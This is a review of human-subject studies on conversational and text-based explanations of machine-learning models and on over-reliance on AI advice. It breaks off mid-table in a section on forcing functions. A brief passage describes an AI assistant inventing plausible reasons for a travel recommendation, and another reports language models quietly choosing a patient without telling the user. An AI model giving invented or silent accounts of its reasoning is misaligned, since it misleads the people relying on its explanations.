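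Another surgeon asked whether the effect of age was a curve instead of a straight line. That surgeon understood the model well enough to question one of its assumptions, and Berman later found a slight curve in the data. Two others were unsure how to tell a patient where the predictions came from. One asked whether they could say the predictions were based on people who had given similar answers to the questionnaire. That would be wrong, because the model learns from all patients with the same diagnosis, and Berman added a note to the tool explaining this.

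The surgeons could therefore interpret the reasons for a prediction more easily than the method behind it. Berman did not score their understanding or test their decisions, and a single volunteered answer is weak evidence. The prototype also displayed fixed text and charts instead of holding a conversation. Berman has designed software to manage such conversations but has yet to test it on users.

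### Replacing the expert with software

The Singapore experiment shows that an informed partner can clear up confusion that rereading does not. The participants thought they were chatting with a program, so the gain probably did not come from knowing that a human expert was helping. But a real program would have to recognize, as the experts did, that a participant asked about heat sensors because they had misunderstood a word. Only tests of software, such as TalkToModel and a system that discusses loan approvals, can show how much of the gain remains without the expert.

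Software could also answer some questions better than a person. Forty-two of the 397 questions were about other kinds of explanation or what would happen in a different case. A program with access to the model can quickly run a new case, whereas a human expert without that access can only make an educated guess.

Imitating human explainers too closely would be a mistake, because they sometimes make up reasons. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an AI assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant replies that he mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. The reply fits the conversation so well that he does not question it, but he has no way of knowing whether those remarks influenced the recommendation.

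Berman limits the program to what the model can support. In a rewritten version of the X-ray conversation, the patient asks what might be causing the low oxygen, and the program answers that it has no information about causes, although a doctor could have suggested some. Berman also considers letting a program offer such outside knowledge if it names the source, so that the patient can tell a general medical fact from the model's reason.

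## TalkToModel and the loan-approval experiment: conversational software tested

TalkToModel is a program that answers typed questions about a prediction model. Several of its developers had interviewed the doctors and policy researchers who wanted to question a model as they would a colleague, and they built the program to let people do that. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) reports that people found correct answers about a model far more often with the program than with a conventional dashboard. But knowing when to believe a model is harder than finding facts about it. In a later experiment on loan approvals, people who could question an AI adviser accepted more of its mistakes than people who got no explanation.

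### From a typed question to an answer

TalkToModel works with any model that sorts cases into classes using a table of data. In the user study, the model predicted whether a patient had diabetes from eight inputs, or features, including blood glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). Suppose a nurse types, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" The program translates this into a formal query:

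`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

A small language model called T5 translates each question into a query. The developers wrote 687 templates, each pairing a question with its query and leaving blanks in both. For each new dataset, software fills the blanks with the dataset's column names and values. This typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 examples, which the developers use to train T5.

A language model can easily produce a query that makes no sense, so the program lets T5 choose only words that could legally come next. A feature name must match a column in the table. The number after "greater than" must be one the nurse typed, which here means 3 or 35. The resulting query may still be wrong, but the program can always run it.

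To run this query, the program selects the patients over 35 and calculates feature importance for them. Different methods can give different rankings, so it tries SHAP and four settings of LIME and keeps the most faithful result. It measures faithfulness by adding small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest and checking how far the prediction moves:

score = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(K)

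Here D(*k*) is the average movement in the prediction when the program disturbs the top *k* features together, and *K* is half the number of features, which is 4 for the diabetes model. Suppose that for one patient SHAP ranks glucose first and age second, while LIME ranks insulin first and glucose second. Disturbing glucose alone moves the prediction by 4 points, and disturbing glucose and age together moves it by 5. Disturbing insulin alone moves it by 1 point, and disturbing insulin and glucose together moves it by 4. The first two terms add up to 4 + 5 = 9 for SHAP and 1 + 4 = 5 for LIME, so SHAP is ahead.

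Most of the interviewed practitioners had wanted a system that chose the explanation method for them. Slack and colleagues found that the explanations TalkToModel chose were more faithful than SHAP or any single setting of LIME in five of six comparisons. However, TalkToModel was likely to do well because it selects explanations by nearly the same test used in those comparisons, which involves changing features and measuring how far the prediction moves.

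Finally, the program puts the result into a template that people wrote in advance, as in MYCIN. The nurse gets a sentence that restates which patients the answer covers and then lists the three features. No language model composes the reply, so it cannot contain an invented reason.

The nurse can then ask a follow-up question about "these people", and the program looks back through the conversation to find which patients she means. In an example from Slack and colleagues, a user who has been asking about patients over 30 asks which of them the model usually gets wrong. The program fits a small decision tree to the model's errors and prints its rules. One rule covers 53 patients, and the model was wrong about 33 of them. Another covers eight patients over 57 with a BMI above 26.95 and glucose above 125, and the model was wrong about five of them. The rules roughly describe where the model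 makes errors, which feature importance and counterfactuals do not, though a pattern in eight patients could easily be chance.

Translating questions into queries is the weakest step. Online workers reworded sample questions about three datasets, and T5 produced exactly the right query for 77% of the questions about diabetes, 66% of those about rearrest and 64% of those about loans. When a question needed a combination of operations that was not in the training examples, those figures fell to 51%, 24% and 45%. If T5 produces the wrong query, the user receives a correct answer to a different question. She can catch the mistake if she notices that the reply describes the wrong patients.

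Newer systems use general-purpose language models for this step. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe one in which the language model only chooses from 20 ready-made functions. It never receives the results, which keeps patients' records private and prevents it from altering an explanation. The researchers tested six models, most of them small and fast, on 343 messages. The models chose the right function with the right details for 72% to 90% of the messages. When a message did not identify the patient, two models sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user.

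### Looking up facts about a diabetes model

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 health workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. After a tutorial on each tool, each person answered five questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49. Another was what probability of diabetes the model would predict if patient 293 lowered their BMI by five. Every question was answerable with either tool, but participants could also choose "Could not determine".

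| | Health workers: dashboard | Health workers: TalkToModel | Trained in machine learning: dashboard | Trained in machine learning: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 75% | 86% | 74% | 94% |
| Attempted questions answered correctly | 66% | 92% | 63% | 100% |
| All questions answered correctly | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row multiplies the two above it. TalkToModel was also faster, with a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 for the dashboard. Of the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Only 54% of the people trained in machine learning agreed, although they had correctly answered every question they attempted with it. One of them preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without help.

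The dashboard's main problem was that people could not find the right view. Health workers made 47% of their dashboard mistakes on two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer these questions, a user had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of individual predictions, select the patient and compare the features.

Barbu and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they compared their chat system with a dashboard that used the same heart-disease model and explanation methods. They asked five people with health backgrounds which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. With the chat, four answered correctly. The participants found the chat easier to use but trusted the two about equally, and the three who gave interviews wanted both in one tool.

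The chat caused a different misunderstanding. When Barbu and colleagues asked which model made the predictions, one participant named the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who believes this may judge a diagnosis by their experience with chatbots, which has no bearing on the heart-disease model's reliability. The researchers recruited ten people but discarded half the responses, which showed signs of AI-written answers or other cheating. With only five participants left, the study can identify such misunderstandings but not estimate how common they are.

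The TalkToModel study is larger, but it measured a narrow kind of understanding. Participants kept the tool open while they answered, so they could copy a correct answer without learning anything about the model. They never had to decide whether a prediction was right. The questions were also close to those the program was built to handle, and participants could type them in almost word for word. That may be why the program failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages, despite its weaker results on reworded questions. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to query could give people without technical training "a false sense of trust".

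### Ten loan applications and a fallible adviser

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation helps people make decisions. Their 306 online participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers selected the applications so that the AI was right about seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI had scored about 60%. Participants earned £4, plus 5 pence for each correct decision.

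There were five groups of 61 or 62 people:

- The *no explanation* group saw only the AI's recommendation.
- The *dashboard* group could also open five kinds of explanation on separate tabs: feature importance, a counterfactual, a curve, a what-if tool and a path through a decision tree.
- The *scripted chat* group got the same five explanations by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- The *steered chat* group used the same script, with added prompts about the three features that each participant had named as most important to their own first decision.
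- The *language-model chat* group could type any question. GPT-4 chose an explanation method and described the result in its own words.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
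| Held firm against wrong advice (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

People who started with the right answer and received wrong advice kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language-model chat. All four groups with explanations kept the right answer significantly less often than the group without them, and the language-model group did so significantly less often than the dashboard group.

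The explanations also seemed to help people accept correct advice, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only the scripted chat group switched to correct advice significantly more than the group without explanations. Even that result is doubtful, because the overall test's p-value of 0.026 was above the 0.0125 threshold the researchers had set to allow for testing several hypotheses. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). Every group averaged below 70%, so participants would have done better, on average, by accepting all of the AI's recommendations.

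The accuracy and agreement figures also show that both the people with the language-model chat and those without explanations were poor at telling good advice from bad. Out of every 100 recommendations, 70 were right and 30 were wrong. People with the chat, who could discuss each case at length, agreed with 89 and made 63 correct decisions. They must therefore have agreed with 61 of the 70 right recommendations (87%) and 28 of the 30 wrong ones (93%). By the same calculation, people without explanations agreed with 76% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones.

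Some participants had probably made the same mistakes as the AI before they saw its advice. The AI was highly confident in two of its three errors, and the applications it misclassified with such confidence may mislead people too. The ratio for holding firm excludes cases where the participant's first answer was wrong. This makes it a coarse measure, because each person had at most three chances to resist wrong advice, and only when their first answer was right.

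### Did the chat improve understanding?

He and colleagues write in their abstract that the chat can produce "a better understanding of the AI system among users" than the dashboard, but they found no support for that hypothesis when they tested it. Participants rated three statements about how well they understood the AI and its explanations, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard, the scripted chat and the steered chat. On the study's one objective measure, the language-model chat group did significantly worse than each of those three groups.

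The abstract also reports higher trust with the chat, but the evidence for this is nearly as weak. People with the dashboard, the scripted chat or the steered chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. The two chat groups gave slightly higher ratings than the dashboard group, but the difference was not significant. Two other trust scales showed no significant effect.

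The objective measure is also flawed. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP ranking for the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but thought it used the wrong criteria would get a low score. High scores may therefore partly reflect agreement with the model. Participants with higher scores agreed with the AI more often (r = 0.47) and resisted wrong advice less often (r = −0.30). They were also more accurate (r = 0.33), as expected when the AI is usually right.

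He and colleagues suggest that explanations caused over-reliance through the illusion of explanatory depth. In support, participants who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the important features held firm less often (r = −0.29). But the researchers did not ask anyone to explain the AI and then rate their understanding again, which is the usual test for the illusion. A trusting attitude could also be a simpler explanation for at least part of the link, because people who were more inclined to trust automated systems in general rated their own understanding higher and held firm less often.

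The result for the language-model chat is the most striking but needs particular caution. The researchers preregistered the other four groups, publicly recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They added the language-model group later and recruited its members separately, so its participants may have differed from those in the other groups.

The language-model group also saw a different mix of explanations. Its members looked at an average of 3.6 curves each, compared with 13.5 in the scripted-chat group, and made more use of counterfactuals, feature importance and what-if queries. GPT-4's fluent wording may therefore not be the only reason for their over-reliance. Some of them also asked the chat for its opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the chat agreed with the AI's recommendation, they may have taken this as a second opinion, even though the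 chat was there to explain that recommendation. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models could be more careful or more persuasive.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

Nobody in the TalkToModel study made a decision with the model, although He and colleagues describe the result as better team performance. The right answer to every question was whatever the model did, so believing the model could not lead participants to a wrong answer. In the loan experiment, believing the AI led to a wrong decision for three of the ten applicants. If the AI had been right about all ten, the same readiness to agree would have raised accuracy, and the scripted chat would have looked successful.

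The dashboards also differed. In the diabetes study, much of TalkToModel's advantage came from finding the right view for the user. The loan dashboard had only five tabs, so a chat could not reduce searching as much, and the groups with a chat took longer.

Neither study gave people making decisions an easy way to learn where the model fails. None of the five explanation methods in the loan experiment described the AI's typical errors. TalkToModel can describe them, but no question in its user study required this. A chat might still improve decisions if it helped people learn where the model fails, as well as why it makes each prediction.

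### A deliberately flawed bicycle forecast

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, ran a pilot study that comes closer to testing this. They asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would rent out, with help from a model the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Some of the model's errors were easy to notice, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Everyone saw the model's prediction and a curve for each feature. One group could also question a chat assistant that ran on an OpenAI language model and had access to the prediction model. The other group could read fixed questions and answers on the same topics.

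Participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each one. The model predicted half of these well and half badly. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance, and answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. Unlike the participants in the TalkToModel study, they had to rely on what they had learned.

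| | Chat | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers on where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model alone |

Both groups made better predictions than the model, but the differences between the two groups were small and not significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, which seems too confident for a pilot with 42 people. By a rough calculation from their figures, the true average error with the chat could be anywhere from about 10 rentals lower to 15 higher than with the fixed answers. Since people beat the model by only about 21 rentals, a difference of 10 would be substantial.

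Participants also made only modest use of the available help. They may have learned most of what they needed from the curves and the rest from the feedback on each practice case, much as players learned Marvin's errors without any explanation. Because every participant had some form of assistance, the pilot cannot show whether either form was better than none. Kruschel and colleagues plan a full study with an unassisted group, a model that people cannot read directly, and a more realistic error rate.

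In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) propose another experiment, which would measure reliance directly by comparing dialogue with static charts in a task where people try to detect deception. They expect dialogue to help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but the proposal contains no results. Until results from such studies are available, the loan experiment remains the main large test of whether conversation improves reliance on a model's advice.

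### Adding text to a chart

A developer can also have a language model describe another model's explanation without offering a conversation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 128 people and seven explanatory charts on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each participant saw every chart once by itself and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had received an image of the chart and some background on the model being explained.

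Agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale with the text, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations written by GPT-4o, showed similar gains. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Truss and colleagues did not test what people had learned or whether they relied on the right predictions. They acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding.

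These ratings are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, so its text about circuit boards included the fact that similar charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That could increase readers' trust even if they still couldn't read the chart. Second, people spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps the text saved them time puzzling over the chart, but some may have skimmed it.

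Some evidence suggests that generated text can improve objective understanding. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier project, XAIStories, which used language models to turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short narratives. General users found the SHAP narratives more convincing than the original output in 93% of cases, and they tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. The narratives did not affect whether users agreed with the model's decisions.

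Adding a language model creates another place for errors, because the text may misrepresent a chart that may already misrepresent the model being explained. A system called Explingo addresses errors in the text by having one language model describe the SHAP values and another grade the description for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Even a perfect grade would not show that the SHAP values accurately described the model being explained.

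Marusich and colleagues then measured decisions in a preregistered experiment, in which 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions, and three-quarters also read its explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but they led people to follow the predictions more often, both when GPT-4o was right and when it was wrong. Because GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, the results may not apply directly to text about another model.

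## Credit explanations that people misread, and a dialogue that corrected them

Experiments with conversational software usually test whether people understand a model or decide well with it, not whether they read its explanations correctly. In *Explanation Navigator*, Yueqing Xuan, Kacper Sokol and Danula Hettiachchi (2026) found that people generally read a credit explanation correctly for what it showed. But when they wanted to know something it did not show, they often made up an answer without realising they had. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. A chatbot that first told people why the explanation couldn't answer their question worked better.

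### Answers that the explanation did not contain

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people for 70 to 90 minutes each. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. The participants looked at the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network scored applicants from 0 to 100 using six facts about them, such as how much of their available credit they used and how often they paid on time. The lender approved anyone who scored at least 50, and Alex scored 31.

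The participants studied three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: a feature-importance chart, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as one input varied. For each, they answered the same four questions using only that explanation: which three inputs had affected the score most, whether a particular input had raised or lowered it, whether the score would go up or down if that input increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions.

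| Explanation | What it can answer | A question it can't answer | People who answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which inputs mattered most, and whether each raised or lowered the score | Would increasing an input raise the score? | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | What Alex could change to reach 50 | Which inputs mattered most? | 7 of 9 |
| Curves | How the score responds to changes in an input, and what Alex could change | Which inputs mattered most? | 9 of 9 |

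One participant saw that three inputs had contributed negatively to Alex's score and concluded, "so their values were low and we need to increase them." But an input can also contribute negatively because it is too high. Suppose using 30% of available credit adds 4 points to an applicant's score, and every 10 percentage points above or below 30% reduces that contribution by 2. An applicant who uses none of their credit and one who uses 60% both get 4 − 6 = −2 points, so they see the same bar on the chart. Using another 10 percentage points would raise the first applicant's score by 2 points and lower the second's by 2. The bar is accurate for both applicants, but neither can tell from it whether to use more credit or less.

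The counterfactual misled people in a different way. Seven participants assumed that the inputs Alex needed to change were the ones that had mattered most. Ines, for example, would have got her loan if her monthly repayments had been €300 instead of €600. But her repayments accounted for four of the 19 points between her and a typical applicant, fewer than either her income or her missed payment.

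When shown the curves, all nine participants judged an input's importance by the slope or shape of its curve. A steep curve means that changing the input would change the score a lot. But if Alex pays on time about as often as the average applicant, his payment record may have contributed almost nothing to his score, even if its curve is steep.

All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants. Ines's case shows why this can be wrong. Her income curve drops suddenly at €2,500 because the model penalises a missed payment more heavily below that income. An applicant who had never missed a payment would not have this drop in their curve.

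Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from software engineering, where an abstraction leaks if it hides details that its users turn out to need. Readers can use a feature-importance chart to see what mattered most without knowing how the software made it. But to see that the chart can't tell them what to change, they need to know that it compares the applicant's current details with an average applicant's. Readers who don't know this fill the gap with a guess. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady warn of a similar problem with explanations of language models. They argue that people are especially likely to fill gaps in these explanations from their own experience, because everyone feels that they understand language.

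### Bigger samples and trained users

Nine interviews can show how people go wrong, but they are too few to estimate how often. Chromik and colleagues' lending study had more participants, with 40 supervised by a researcher and 107 taking part online without supervision. After exploring the feature-importance display, the supervised group rated their understanding of the model at 4.60 out of 7 on average, and the online group rated theirs at 4.75. Both groups then answered eight questions about what the model would predict. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

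Six of the supervised participants thought aloud during the task. They could follow the reasons for a single prediction but found it hard to judge how typical those reasons were. Some generalized from a few cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed the effect of another input. Some expected the risk to move steadily in one direction as an input increased, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

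The online participants spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten for the supervised group. They were also more confident in their predictions, although their answers were less accurate. Writing out how the model worked and taking the test barely changed how well they thought they understood it. Their average rating fell only when they saw their results, from 4.63 to 3.64. People working alone may therefore need someone to show them their mistakes, because trying to explain the model does not always reveal them.

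Technical training does not prevent misreading either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP to explain the model, while others had a model simple enough to plot as one curve per input. The researchers had put typical faults into the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average for the whole dataset, so the models predicted unusually high incomes at that age.

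Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump at 38. Another accepted it, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

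Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. The researchers showed about half of the respondents charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw correct charts, but their confidence in the explanations was not significantly lower, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all the charts, only 18.3% of respondents gave the model a low rating for readiness.

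People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. Those who saw the simpler model's curves also read their charts more accurately than those who saw SHAP charts. One of the 11 data scientists said it was hard to evaluate what the tool showed without starting from a hypothesis, and wanted to know what would happen after they had made an evaluation: "can the tool follow up?"

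### Why more explanations left the mistakes in place

People may misread an explanation because it lacks the information they want, so Xuan and colleagues put all three explanations of Alex's score on one dashboard. Together, the explanations could answer all four questions. Most participants settled on one explanation they liked and kept using it, instead of looking for the one that suited each question. They consulted the others only to confirm what they already thought.

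One participant had used the curves to judge which inputs mattered most, although the curves cannot show this. The feature-importance chart seemed to match this conclusion, which the participant took as proof that the curves could show importance. Another participant couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases on the feature-importance chart, so they ignored it and relied on the curves.

The participants then questioned an ordinary chatbot, which picked an explanation to suit each question. This made the right information easier to find, but the chatbot never told participants what was wrong with their earlier reasoning, and many of their mistakes remained. One participant asked about feature importance and received a ranking for all applicants, which differed from the ranking for Alex. They found this "very confusing" because the chatbot did not tell them that the two charts were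 for different questions. Another read about feature importance but still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual must be the important ones.

### Explanations that confirm what people believe

The participants who looked for agreement on the dashboard showed signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's beliefs and discount information that does not. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured how this bias affects what people learn from explanations.

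In their first experiment, 607 members of the public decided whether to lend money to strangers. Participants doubled their money if the borrower repaid them and lost it otherwise. They saw ten facts about each borrower, including personality traits such as agreeableness, patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI that predicted whether the borrower would repay, then repeated the first ten alone. Some participants saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw how much each fact contributed to each prediction.

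At first, participants gave the most weight to agreeableness. When the explanations showed that it had almost no effect on the AI's predictions, participants gave it 45% less weight, but they went back to relying on it once the explanations were gone. The explanations also showed that the AI favoured patient borrowers and marked down competitive ones, as participants already tended to do. Participants then gave both traits more weight, and continued to do so after the explanations were removed.

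This made their decisions worse. With the AI's help, people who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only predictions. The main problem was with decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people with explanations refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for people without them. The AI had already counted competitiveness against these borrowers and still predicted that they would repay, so people who refused because of it were in effect counting it twice. People who had seen explanations still made worse decisions after the AI's help ended, with 56.5% correct compared with 62.7% for the other group.

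The second experiment tested whether expertise protects people from this bias. 153 property professionals estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. They also estimated how much the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters each raised or lowered the price. Some then saw an AI's price predictions with SHAP values for these three features, and everyone gave their estimates again.

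| | Explanation agreed with the professional about the direction of the effect | Explanation disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €47 | €30 |
| Beliefs held with high confidence | €45 | €15 |

The table shows how far the professionals' later estimates moved for each extra €100 that the explanations attributed to a feature. The estimates moved more when the explanations agreed with what the professionals already thought. This difference was largest for beliefs they were confident about and was not significant for beliefs they held with low confidence.

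Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their existing beliefs, which seems too strict. A professional with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect that an explanation contradicting it is wrong, especially since the explanation describes the model and not the housing market. The investors in the first experiment had less reason for such suspicion, because they had no special expertise in judging borrowers.

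The explanations also led the professionals to apply a pattern outside the market it came from, much as the nine interviewees applied Alex's curves to other applicants. Their last task was to price a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany that the AI had not covered and that has a very different housing market. The explanations had shown that the AI predicted higher prices for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne if the district had many Green voters. For Chemnitz, people who had seen those explanations gave an average estimate of €6,092 for a district with many Green voters and €3,140 for one with few. People who had seen only predictions gave €4,600 and €5,141. The evidence for an effect is weaker for the districts with many Green voters, and the explanations did not make the estimates significantly more or less accurate overall.

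### Correcting the mistake before answering the question

Learning researchers have found that people can read correct information and still keep a misconception if nothing points out the conflict. A refutation text states the misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis that found such texts help people learn, and a 2017 study in which people were more likely to give up a false belief when they were given an explanation as well as told it was false. According to one theory, new information cannot erase an old belief, so a person has to think about the two together to revise the old one.

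Xuan and colleagues used these ideas to build a new chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. The user starts with a single explanation on the screen and types a question about it. The program then takes up to four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that. For this it consults notes, written by the researchers, on what each type of explanation is for, how the software produces it and what readers cannot infer from it.
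3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the program tells the user why.
4. It then produces an explanation that can, and says why this one is suitable.

Suppose someone is looking at Alex's feature-importance chart and asks whether using more credit would raise his score. An ordinary chatbot would show the curve for credit use. The Navigator first explains that the chart compares Alex's current details with an average applicant's, so it accounts for his current score but does not predict what would happen if he changed something. It then shows the curve and keeps the original chart on the screen so the user can compare the two. If the user had asked which input mattered most, the program would have answered from the chart and skipped the last two steps.

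The program uses the user's question to choose which limitation to mention. Xuan and colleagues decided against printing a list of limitations under every chart because each method has many, and readers would have to work out which ones affected their question.

The program uses the language model GPT-5.1 to interpret questions and word the replies, while separate software calculates the explanations. When the researchers checked 100 questions from their later experiment, the language model had chosen the right tool for 83. For the other 17, the user could have received a correct explanation that did not answer their question.

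### Testing the corrections

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. About half saw feature-importance charts and the rest saw curves. Within each half, one group saw the explanations with a short note on what they showed. A second group used a version of the chatbot that stopped after telling them why the explanation couldn't answer their question, and a third used the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

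Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation in front of them gave enough information to answer four. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct responses | Explanation only | Chatbot that only gave the reason | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
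| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the full chatbot were more than twice as likely to recognise an unanswerable question about a feature-importance chart, and more than three times as likely with a curve. They also did better on the answerable questions, by 12.8 percentage points for feature importance and 13.4 for curves. Greater caution alone could explain the first result, because "cannot tell" was the right answer to every unanswerable question, but it would have made people do worse on the answerable ones.

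Telling people why an explanation could not answer their question helped, but then showing them one that could helped considerably more. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing the two explanations side by side makes the limits of the original clearer. They estimate that more than three-quarters of people's questions went beyond the scope of the explanation on the screen, so people had many chances to make the comparison.

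A satisfaction survey would not have shown most of this improvement. People who used the full chatbot did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than people without a chatbot did. People who learned only why the feature-importance chart could not answer their questions rated it as less detailed than people who saw it without a chatbot did. The chart was equally detailed for both groups, but the chatbot had drawn attention to what was missing.

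The experiment did not test an ordinary chatbot that supplies a suitable explanation without correcting the user. The researchers left it out because it had failed to correct mistakes reliably in the interviews, but those involved only nine people. An ordinary chatbot might have produced much of the same gain.

People without a chatbot spent about 10 minutes on the study, compared with 16 for the others, so some of the difference in results may come from extra time with the explanations. Time cannot explain why the full chatbot did better than the one that only gave reasons, since those two groups spent nearly the same time.

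The practice also resembled the test. The researchers instructed the chatbot groups to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and suggested questions similar to those in the test. They had also written the program's notes with the interviewees' mistakes in mind, and the test checked for several of the same mistakes. The chatbot might do less well against errors its designers had not anticipated. Even with this preparation, people who used the full version missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

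Participants in the experiment did not have to accept or reject predictions, so it could not show whether the chatbot improves decisions or reduces over-reliance. In the loan-approval experiment, over-reliance increased with chat. The model behind Alex's score was correct for 73% of applicants, so a loan officer who has learned exactly what each chart can show still needs a way to tell which of the model's predictions are wrong.

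## Systems that put questions to the user

Testers of the Explanation Navigator had to ask it at least ten questions, but loan officers don't have to do that at work. A system can instead question the user, for example by asking for their own answer before it shows its advice. Medicine already has similar methods for preventing hasty diagnoses, including checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and instructions to rule out an alternative. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think it through.

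### Commit, wait or ask

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom weigh each explanation an AI gives, and instead rely on the AI according to their general impression of how good it is. The researchers tested three forcing functions with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour.

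A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who saw rice on the plate but not on the list could catch the mistake.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs added one of three obstacles:

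- **Update:** participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
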